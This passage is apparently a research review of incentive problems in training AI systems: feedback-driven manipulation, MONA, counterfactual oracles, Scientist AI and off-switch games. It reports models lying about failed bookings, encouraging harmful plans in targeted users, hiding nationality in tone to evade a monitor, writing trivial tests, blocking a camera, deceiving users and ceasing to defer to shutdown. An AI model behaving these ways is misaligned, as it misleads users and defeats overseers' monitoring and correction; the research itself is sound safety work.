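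The researchers also trained a reward model, a network that scores solutions, only on whether the final answer was right. Its scores for individual steps matched people's judgements of those steps 85% of the time and matched its own training labels 77% of the time. This is encouraging for mathematics, where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. They warn that manipulation, by contrast, can raise reported satisfaction, so training on outcomes is less likely to teach a model which steps are sound.

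### Language models trained on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on user satisfaction without separating feedback from action. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked to users simulated by language models, and training reinforced replies that got a thumbs up and discouraged those that got a thumbs down. The researchers repeated this cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

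They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, a user describes a temptation such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails but the user can't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice conversations, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who go ahead have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
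- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice instead, leaving only 2% who rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored no worse than before training. Averaging the effects on all users would also have missed almost all of the harm.

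Scoring each reply separately would not have prevented most of this. The therapy and political conversations had only one reply each, so the model could not have increased the user's later satisfaction. The users approved of the harmful replies themselves. Decoupling would not help either, because a user who wants encouragement will rate an encouraging reply highly whichever reply they have just read. The advice conversations are the clearest case for separation, because there the model raised the ratings of its later replies by changing what the user did next.

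The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about whether the booking had succeeded and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political conversations, it still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the filter had let through. Adding standard safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

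No real people took part. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users probably give feedback like this, and that 2% was enough. They also cite a study from the same period in which training on feedback from real annotators led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions.

### Training each step on its own

In January 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and a team at Google DeepMind published *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high score by an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps working together. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains action i on the whole sum of rewards that follow it,

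rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

MONA trains it only on

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

The team compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards in each. The methods differed only in whether later rewards also trained earlier actions.

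Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not coverage. Suppose valid tests earn 0.1 whether they are thorough or trivial, and the code would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the fraction of tests passed to the 0.1, so it favours trivial tests, which earn 1.1, over thorough ones, which earn 0.7. MONA leaves out the later reward for passing when it trains the test-writing step, so both kinds of test earn 0.1.

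After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and code that returned the list unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA model on self-written tests and lower on the researchers' hidden tests. MONA gave its model no incentive to write either trivial or thorough tests, so their quality depended on habits the model already had.

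The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the highest average score possible without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

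The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same teacher's finances favourably when the application listed the teacher as Welsh and doubtfully when it listed the teacher as English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

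One run accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone, probably because earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality. So the monitor didn't teach the model to hide the information.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The intended solution uses one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. If the one-box route takes 5 moves and the two-box route takes 20, they earn 0.95 and 1.80. The overseer's approval was based on the calculated value of each position to an agent that pushes in only one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera, but with MONA it pushed in one box.

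The team also reports a setting in which the methods led to similar behavior. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried various signals, including an opening bid of 0.0001 to indicate a high limit, but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

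### What the agent gives up

MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't optimise the total. In the coding and loan settings, the lost reward came from strategies the researchers didn't want. In other tasks, it may come from good ideas that the overseer doesn't recognise. The researchers give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which expert players at first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would have discouraged it. For this reason, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still find and fix reward hacking.

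The loss needn't reduce the agent to copying its overseer. Let V(s′) be the reward that an expert could expect to collect from the next state s′. If the overseer's approval equals the expected value of V(s′), the MONA agent picks the action that maximises

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)].

A MONA agent therefore chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that does this at every step gets at least as much reward as the expert. If V is the value function of the best possible policy instead of an expert's, MONA finds that policy.

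That second result is less reassuring when the reward is wrong. In Camera Dropbox, the policy that earns the most measured reward blocks the camera. An overseer whose approval correctly predicted that reward would teach a MONA agent to block the camera too. MONA is safe only to the extent that the overseer's approval reflects what the overseer wants, rather than predicts the measured reward.

### When approval depends on results

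The team tested this in the loan setting by replacing the overseer's judgement of the rewritten application with the score that resulted when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. Training still optimised only one step ahead, but the agent again learned to encode nationality in the application's tone, because the tone influenced the frozen model's decision.

A gathering module that learns from results brings back the same incentive, as the critic does in an actor-critic system. According to *MONA*, the safest overseer asks whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. An overseer who predicts how useful the action will be to the agent allows more strategies and is still fairly safe. A prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and raise the approval without telling the overseer why. If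 the overseer waits for the real result, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Most overseers in practice will be learned models, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives an early indication of how they perform. Heath first checked the original result using data that the DeepMind team had released. Agents trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

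Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action is part of the intended behaviour, the other estimates the probability that it is part of reward hacking, and approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

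Much of that apparent safety may come from the agent's incompetence. It averaged −0.363, while an agent that wanders for all 50 moves scores −0.5. Heath trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. More training might improve the agent's work or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also need examples in which somebody has already identified the hacking, whereas MONA's appeal is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise it.

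### Longer plans

The experiments with language models covered very short sequences. The two experiments in *MONA* had two steps each, and the conversations in the thumbs-up study had one or two replies. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful than those trained over one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long sequences improve.

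Camera Dropbox is the main evidence on longer sequences. The DeepMind team varied the horizon, the number of future moves considered in training. With a short horizon and a poor overseer, the agent failed to push in any box. A longer horizon made up for the overseer's errors, but with an even longer one the agent learned to block the camera. In a version with see-through boxes, the agent needed up to three to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to do this. Developers could use this relationship to choose a horizon if they knew how many steps the simplest unwanted strategy takes, but in a realistic setting they won't know.

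Looking fewer steps ahead isn't always safer. *MONA* gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the path worth 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the path worth −91. A short-sighted agent could similarly start a harmful strategy by chance, though the team considers this much less dangerous than training that searches for such a strategy.

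None of these methods stops a network from planning. Language models learn to write coherent paragraphs although their basic training rewards only predicting the next word, and a model trained one step at a time can also learn to work towards distant results. If it picked up a goal from some other part of its training, MONA would not reward it for manipulating people in pursuit of that goal, but might not discourage it either. In the closest test, the agent already blocked the camera every time, and MONA trained it to stop about as quickly as it trained a new agent to do the task. But that agent was a small network on a grid of sixteen squares, and it could not notice that it was in training or behave differently afterwards.

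A more capable agent may also need fewer steps. In the simulated therapy conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model needed only one reply. With MONA, the agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The team therefore advises developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. That could severely restrict a very capable system.

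## The incentives of the gathering module, 2017 to 2026

The designs so far stop an acting agent from interfering with the evidence, but the gathering module is usually a learning system too. It may choose the questions and their wording, and other systems act on the estimates it reports. Rewarding it for the acting agent's success gives it an incentive to ask leading questions. Rewarding it only for learning, or only for accuracy, removes that incentive, but the module may still earn more reward by intruding on people or by making its forecasts come true.

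### When an answer counts as evidence

The module Maxwell proposed in 2018 chooses questions by their value of information. Armstrong feared that some series of questions might lead a person to agree that they want the machine to lobotomise them and keep them in drugged bliss. Such an answer would completely change what the machine does next, so Armstrong expected the module to search for those questions.

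In defence, Maxwell argued from conservation of expected evidence, also called the martingale property, that a question has little value if the module can already predict the person's answer. Armstrong replied that the problem arises when designers program the machine to treat a person's answer as an endorsement of a plan rather than as information it needs.

A small example shows what each of them got right. Suppose ordinary life is worth 10 to everyone. Permanent sedation is worth 100 to someone who wants it and −100 to someone who doesn't, and the module assigns a 1% probability to the person wanting it. If the machine doesn't ask, it leaves the person alone, for an expected value of 10. The module can ask a neutral question, which people answer truthfully, or use leading questions. Everyone who wants sedation says "yes" to leading questions, and so do some or all of the people who don't.

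| Question | Chance of "yes" | Value if the answer is evidence | Value if the answer is an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leading, and half of the unwilling say "yes" | 50.5% | 0 | 45.45 |
| Leading, and everyone says "yes" | 100% | 0 | 90 |

If the module treats answers as evidence, a "yes" that everybody gives leaves the estimate at 1%. The machine still leaves the person alone, so the question was worthless. If the module treats answers as endorsements, the same "yes" makes sedation the right choice, and the leading questions raise the average estimate from 1% to 100%. Maxwell's principle therefore protects people only if the module treats answers as evidence. The endorsement column also applies if the questions actually make people want sedation and the module goes by what they want afterwards.

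A module that doesn't forecast its effect on people, as Maxwell wanted, has no incentive to prefer or avoid leading questions. It assumes truthful answers to leading and non-leading questions, values both at 0.9, and might pick the leading ones because they are shorter. It then treats a "yes" as truthful. To be safe, the module has to model how its wording affects people and discount their answers accordingly.

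Maxwell worried most about the case where the module is already confident of something false. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that the person wants sedation. It expects a value of 98 if it sedates them at once and 99.1 if it asks first, so asking adds only 1.1. If asking carries a penalty of 2, the module won't ask.

### Language models that decide whether to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same calculation to decide when a language-model agent should question its user. The agent works as follows:

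1. It assigns probabilities to the different things the user might want.
2. For each of a small set of closed questions, it predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had heard that answer.
3. It works out how much the question would improve its best action on average, and subtracts a fixed cost for the user's time.
4. It asks the best question if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

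The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. The tasks were guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth 10 and a correct animal guess 1. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking whenever the model was unsure, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

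The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini on the combined animal and disease task, the average rewards were:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

An agent with accurate probabilities can always choose not to ask, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks. The loss of 0.96 in the last row therefore suggests that Gemini overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases, where mistakes had worse consequences.

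In theory, the method treats answers as evidence about a fixed goal, so a question whose answer is known in advance should have no value. But the language model predicts the answer in one step and interprets it in another, and the two steps need not agree, which was also the fault in Taylor's heroin machine.

Suppose a model gives home delivery a 60% probability and predicts that everyone will say "yes" to "Home, as usual?" If it then raises its estimate to 90% after a "yes", it would value the question at 0.3, although the question is worth 0. Developers could catch this error by averaging the later estimates over the predicted answers. Here the average is 90%, but it should equal the original 60%.

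The experiments could not have revealed this kind of steering. The researchers supplied the questions and fixed each user's goal in advance, so the agent couldn't write a leading question or change what anyone wanted. The results do show that a language model can often judge whether a question is worth the user's time.

### Learning by taking people apart

The method also applies the same penalty to every question, whether it concerns the colour of a shirt or a medical symptom. Dong and colleagues recommend letting users decline questions and having agents collect as little data as possible.

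A much more capable system would have other ways to learn. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a hypothetical case in which designers tell an AI that the right utility function depends in some way on its programmers. In that case, a sufficiently advanced AI would by default take the programmers apart to learn everything about them at the molecular level. It would then update on what it found and carry out the plan that scored best.

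Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this, because dissecting a brain makes the estimate more accurate without pushing it in a predictable direction. Suppose the delivery robot's gathering module scores 0.35 for talking to the user and 0.4 for a destructive brain scan. If the module is rewarded only for information, it will choose the scan, because the user's survival doesn't count towards its score.

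Designers could add a penalty for harm, but the module may still be learning what people count as harm. A commenter on Arbital asked about giving a high prior probability to utility functions that favour a small target and assign minus a billion to everything else. Such an AI might well hesitate to dismantle people. The commenter wondered whether it would also take only "baby steps" with everything else until it knew more.

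Arbital proposes an AI that reasons as if it were unfinished and people outside it were trying to complete and correct it. It would allow that its formula linking utility to the programmers may be wrong in a way that adding more probabilities can't capture. The programmers therefore have to be able to watch what it does and correct it. An AI that trusts its formula no longer needs them once it has extracted all the information the formula calls for.

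This is an aim rather than a worked-out design. Arbital warns against relying only on a trained version of it, because nobody could test it thoroughly enough to know how it would behave in a more intelligent system. Arbital recommends adding specific safeguards, such as a suspend button and conservative planning.

Designers can also restrict how the module gets its evidence. If it can only choose from a list of approved questions, it can't order a brain scan. If it learns only from data that people have already collected, it doesn't choose its evidence, but it can still affect people through the estimates it reports.

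### Forecasts that come true because people read them

An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. If its designers reward it for answers that turn out to be true, and it has a lot of freedom in how to phrase them, it may choose an answer that makes itself come true. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks instead want a warning that helps them prevent the predicted harm.

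Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if nobody will read what it says. After it answers, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

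R = I · S(F, o), for example with S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

Here F is the quantity people asked about and o is the oracle's answer. I is 1 if the event hides the answer and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by influencing its readers, even if it could persuade them to release the oracle.

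To test this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would make 6 with nobody reading the forecast, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when people read it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts would get the highest reward by forecasting 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. The design therefore removes the incentive to steer outcomes but makes published forecasts less accurate.

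It also works only for questions that the automatic system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after the first answer is hidden, because the first oracle could predict this and forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

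Holtman's version hides answers only in the planning world, so people see every real answer. The oracle then has to rely on its model of what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Designers could apply the same idea to a gathering module. Suppose the module reports that a user prefers home delivery, the robot delivers there, and the user gets used to it. The estimate has then helped to make itself true. To remove the incentive to produce such estimates, designers could occasionally withhold the estimate from the robot, have a person ask the user what they want, and score the module only on those cases. The module would then be trained to predict what users tell that person, so the person must not ask leading questions.

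Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a list of answers that designers consider safe. Because people read these answers, the answers can still be self-fulfilling. The oracle therefore suits questions where publishing the best answer doesn't change which answer is best. Combining several such oracles is risky. If designers trust messages of at most 5 bits, two 5-bit oracles can together send any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous.

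### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Scientist AI* is a plan to build a general-purpose predictor that has no goals and supplies estimates to whatever person or system acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, combined with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It could help scientists directly or check the actions that AI agents propose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

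LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of the first and little of the other two. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design:

- *Contextualization* sorts the training data. Measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time.
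- The *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the data.
- The *Explainer* suggests unobserved statements that could account for the data. If someone claimed X, "X is true" must be one of them.
- The *Scaffold* is ordinary code that decides what to release. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

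This design records a user's answer in the data as "the user said 'home'". The Predictor has to estimate the probability of a separate statement, "the user wants home delivery". Answers therefore count as evidence and not as endorsements, as Maxwell's argument requires.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of the guardrail. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

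The argument that the Predictor has no goals depends on how developers train it. In another of LawZero's examples, a footballer who plays for Brazil can forecast the World Cup accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. A predictor would have a similar incentive if its training rewarded forecasts for coming true after their release.

Scientist AI's training therefore uses only a fixed dataset. Developers must not reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor based on the effects of its answers, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call *consequence-invariance*. The Predictor can still forecast those effects when someone asks. Developers may add later observations to the dataset for a new round of training, but a company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would break the rule and bring back the incentive that Krueger and colleagues found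 in repeated selection.

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this under certain assumptions:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

They group untrained predictors by their score on the training objective and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a mental-health chatbot might have to get 100 harmful replies past the guardrail for each of 100 users. If the guardrail had an independent 1% chance of missing each reply, the chance of it missing all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

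That number is only an illustration, and it depends heavily on independence, which the theorem doesn't assume. If one mistaken belief lay behind all 10,000 judgements, the chance of the whole set could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors coincide with common ways that predictors differ. In practice, nobody can calculate R or C directly. Tests might show that a claimed value is too low, but they couldn't establish by themselves that it is right.

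The treatment of self-fulfilling forecasts changed between the two papers. In 2025, the system could predict a world in which it didn't exist or had no effect, much like a counterfactual oracle. In 2026, the Scaffold looks for a forecast that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that y is true in context x. For the company above, the equivalent forecast is 10.5. Sometimes there are several such forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both correct, and the Scaffold has to choose between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the less harmful one. The choice still affects what happens, but people can inspect the rule.

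Sometimes any forecast would be wrong once people acted on it. Suppose engineers will repair a bridge if the forecast chance of collapse is at least 50%, and the repair cuts the real chance from 90% to 10%. The Scaffold may then release a forecast of 50%, which is the closest to being correct. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 90%, the chance of collapse without repairs, which is the warning the engineers need.

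### Objections to Scientist AI and progress on it

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a dilemma about guardrails. The paper's theorems show that a Scientist AI weaker than the agent it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt. If the Scientist AI is equally capable, the untrusted agent seems unnecessary. The second half of the dilemma is less convincing, because a predictor can't do an agent's work until somebody adds code that uses its estimates to choose actions.

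That code then brings back the old problems. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the plan, if it succeeded, would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that economic pressure to reduce human oversight pushes developers towards autonomous systems even if safer designs exist. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could have explained the idea better. He said he had focused heavily on predictors without agency, although the design is more compatible with agency than people had thought. The 2026 safety case covers only the Predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent checks and operational controls on the whole system.

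Much of the design has not been built. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They haven't tested whether the Predictor would learn to separate what is true from what people say in subjects where the data contain few verified facts. They also want the Predictor trained from scratch, because an existing language model may already have learned to imitate human drives. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

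A Predictor trained on a fixed dataset doesn't ask questions, so to use it as a gathering module, designers would have to let the Scaffold choose them, perhaps by using the Predictor's probabilities to calculate each question's value of information. The Scaffold's rules would then have to penalize intrusion and exclude destructive ways of learning, because the Predictor has no preference about either.

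## The case for an agent that values learning, 2016 to 2026

An acting agent that gains nothing from evidence about human preferences has no reason to look for that evidence or to help people provide it. Other researchers want the agent to have that reason. They design agents that are uncertain about what people want and score well only by satisfying people's actual preferences, so these agents often do better by asking and by accepting a refusal. The delivery robot that treated the user's wish as an unknown fact was an agent of this kind, and feedback was worth 0.4 to it.

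### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the machine shares the human's reward function but has to learn it from what the human does. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the simplest version, both players can see everything else.

In 2021 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the inventors of CIRL, explained to the interviewer Daniel Filan how it differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In his example, a robot watches someone get up, wash their face and drink coffee. If the robot infers the person's reward function and maximises it as its own, it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it makes the coffee while the person is washing. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people don't know the machine is watching, whereas in an assistance game they know and can act in ways that make their goals clearer.

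Hadfield-Menell did not claim that building such systems with 2021 technology would reduce extreme risks. He thought the available statistical methods could not track uncertainty about goals well enough in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had tried to solve with compensation. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its utility to the human, U. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the robot off.

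Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so Rob would book if it had to decide alone. But Rob can also defer to Alice, who knows what she wants and will approve only if the hotel is worth at least 0 to her. There is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright.

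The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents, which have a 40% chance of occurring and would cost her 20 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who always chooses correctly, the gain from deferring over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the advantage of deferring over switching off, and the second is its advantage over acting at once. In the hotel example, they are 18 and 8. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is the value-of-information theorem again, with Alice's decision as the observation. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, unlike an agent given too large a bonus for shutting down.

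The result depends on the human's choice being connected to U. If Alice approved with a fixed probability p regardless of what she thought of the hotel, deferring would be worth 10p, which is never more than the 10 Rob gets by booking. The robot has no reason to accept an off switch that is used at random.

The robot must also be uncertain about U, because a robot that is sure of U will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task, and the toddler can't tell when the car is going wrong, so it shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

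Most people fall somewhere between the toddler and the perfect judge. To model them, the researchers assume that the human approves with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

so that mistakes are common only when little is at stake. A larger β means a more erratic human. The robot's incentive to defer grows with its own uncertainty and shrinks as β rises. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates human preferences with a machine-learning model. If the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain for it to leave the switch alone. The paper warns against using learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

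### When Rob stops deferring

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had already pointed out that a robot can't always trust the human to be rational. Neth shows how little distrust it takes. Suppose Rob believes that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and that with probability ε her answer will be misleading. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. Booking outright is worth 40. Deferring is worth

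0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

so Rob stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for the original hotel gives 18 − 26ε.

| What Rob believes the hotel is worth to Alice | Booking outright | Deferring to reliable answers | Deferring if 2% of answers mislead | Rob stops deferring when ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 | 17.5 | 31% |
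| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.7 | 1.2% |

People probably mislead each other less often when a lot is at stake, as they do in the model with β, and this would raise the thresholds. But Neth points out that if Rob is confident enough, any chance of a misleading answer can make it stop deferring.

Rob still values learning in this example, because it would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself. But with ε at 2%, it would book the hotel even if she said "no", because it would still calculate the hotel's average value as about 2.8. Deferring means agreeing in advance to do as Alice says, which the value-of-information theorem does not cover.

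Neth accepts the reply that Rob is right to overrule an unreliable answer if its prior beliefs about Alice are sound. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing down the right reward function. If Rob's obedience depends on its prior, designers have to write down the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. In a more serious case, Rob might be confident about a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and carry it out without asking.

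Agents may also fail to value learning because they may not meet the theorem's conditions. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an agent can turn down free information because the information might be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent can't be certain it will update correctly, and refusing information may then be rational.

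Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove a machine beneficial must choose between strong assumptions, which yield interesting theorems that may not apply to real machines, and weak assumptions, which apply to more machines but prove little. The graphical tests for separated agents have a similar problem because they depend on a complete diagram.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

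*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an assistant that shares people's goals will always keep them well informed in games where neither player sees everything. In the paper, an action counts as interference if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human strictly more information. One signal is strictly more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, but not the other way round.

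In one of their examples, the assistant has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine that isn't recording error messages. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without error messages, running it is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns the messages back on, the human runs the experiment only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the messages on and reveals its own failures, whereas training on human approval can teach a system to hide its failures.

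But Emmons and colleagues also find three reasons for even a perfectly helpful assistant to interfere.

The assistant may know something the human doesn't. For example, the human might ask for a list of the available versions of CUDA when only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If four are available and one is compatible, a human choosing at random picks the compatible version a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the other three from the list, the human always picks it.

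This incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can effortlessly tell the human everything. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Whether the shortened list counts as interference also depends on what the human knows about the assistant. Someone who knows that it removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that at least one best pair of strategies always avoids interference in this wider sense, which compares whole policies.

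A human is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. An assistant will later have to choose between a machine like these and one built for graphics chips, and it doesn't know which the human prefers. To find out, it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watches which one the human picks.

The assistant deceives its user here because the evidence is valuable to it. This incentive to deceive disappears if both sides can communicate freely. It also disappears if the human gives up their immediate preference and uses the choice as a code, but Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to do this.

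**The human makes mistakes.** A command has two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so a human who reads the summary expects that setting to be worth 4. Suppose the human follows the earlier formula for mistakes, with β = 1 and U as the difference in expected value between the settings. With the summary, they choose correctly 98.2% of the time and get 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 73.1% of the time when the right setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7. They then get only 3.86 on average, so the assistant withholds the manual.

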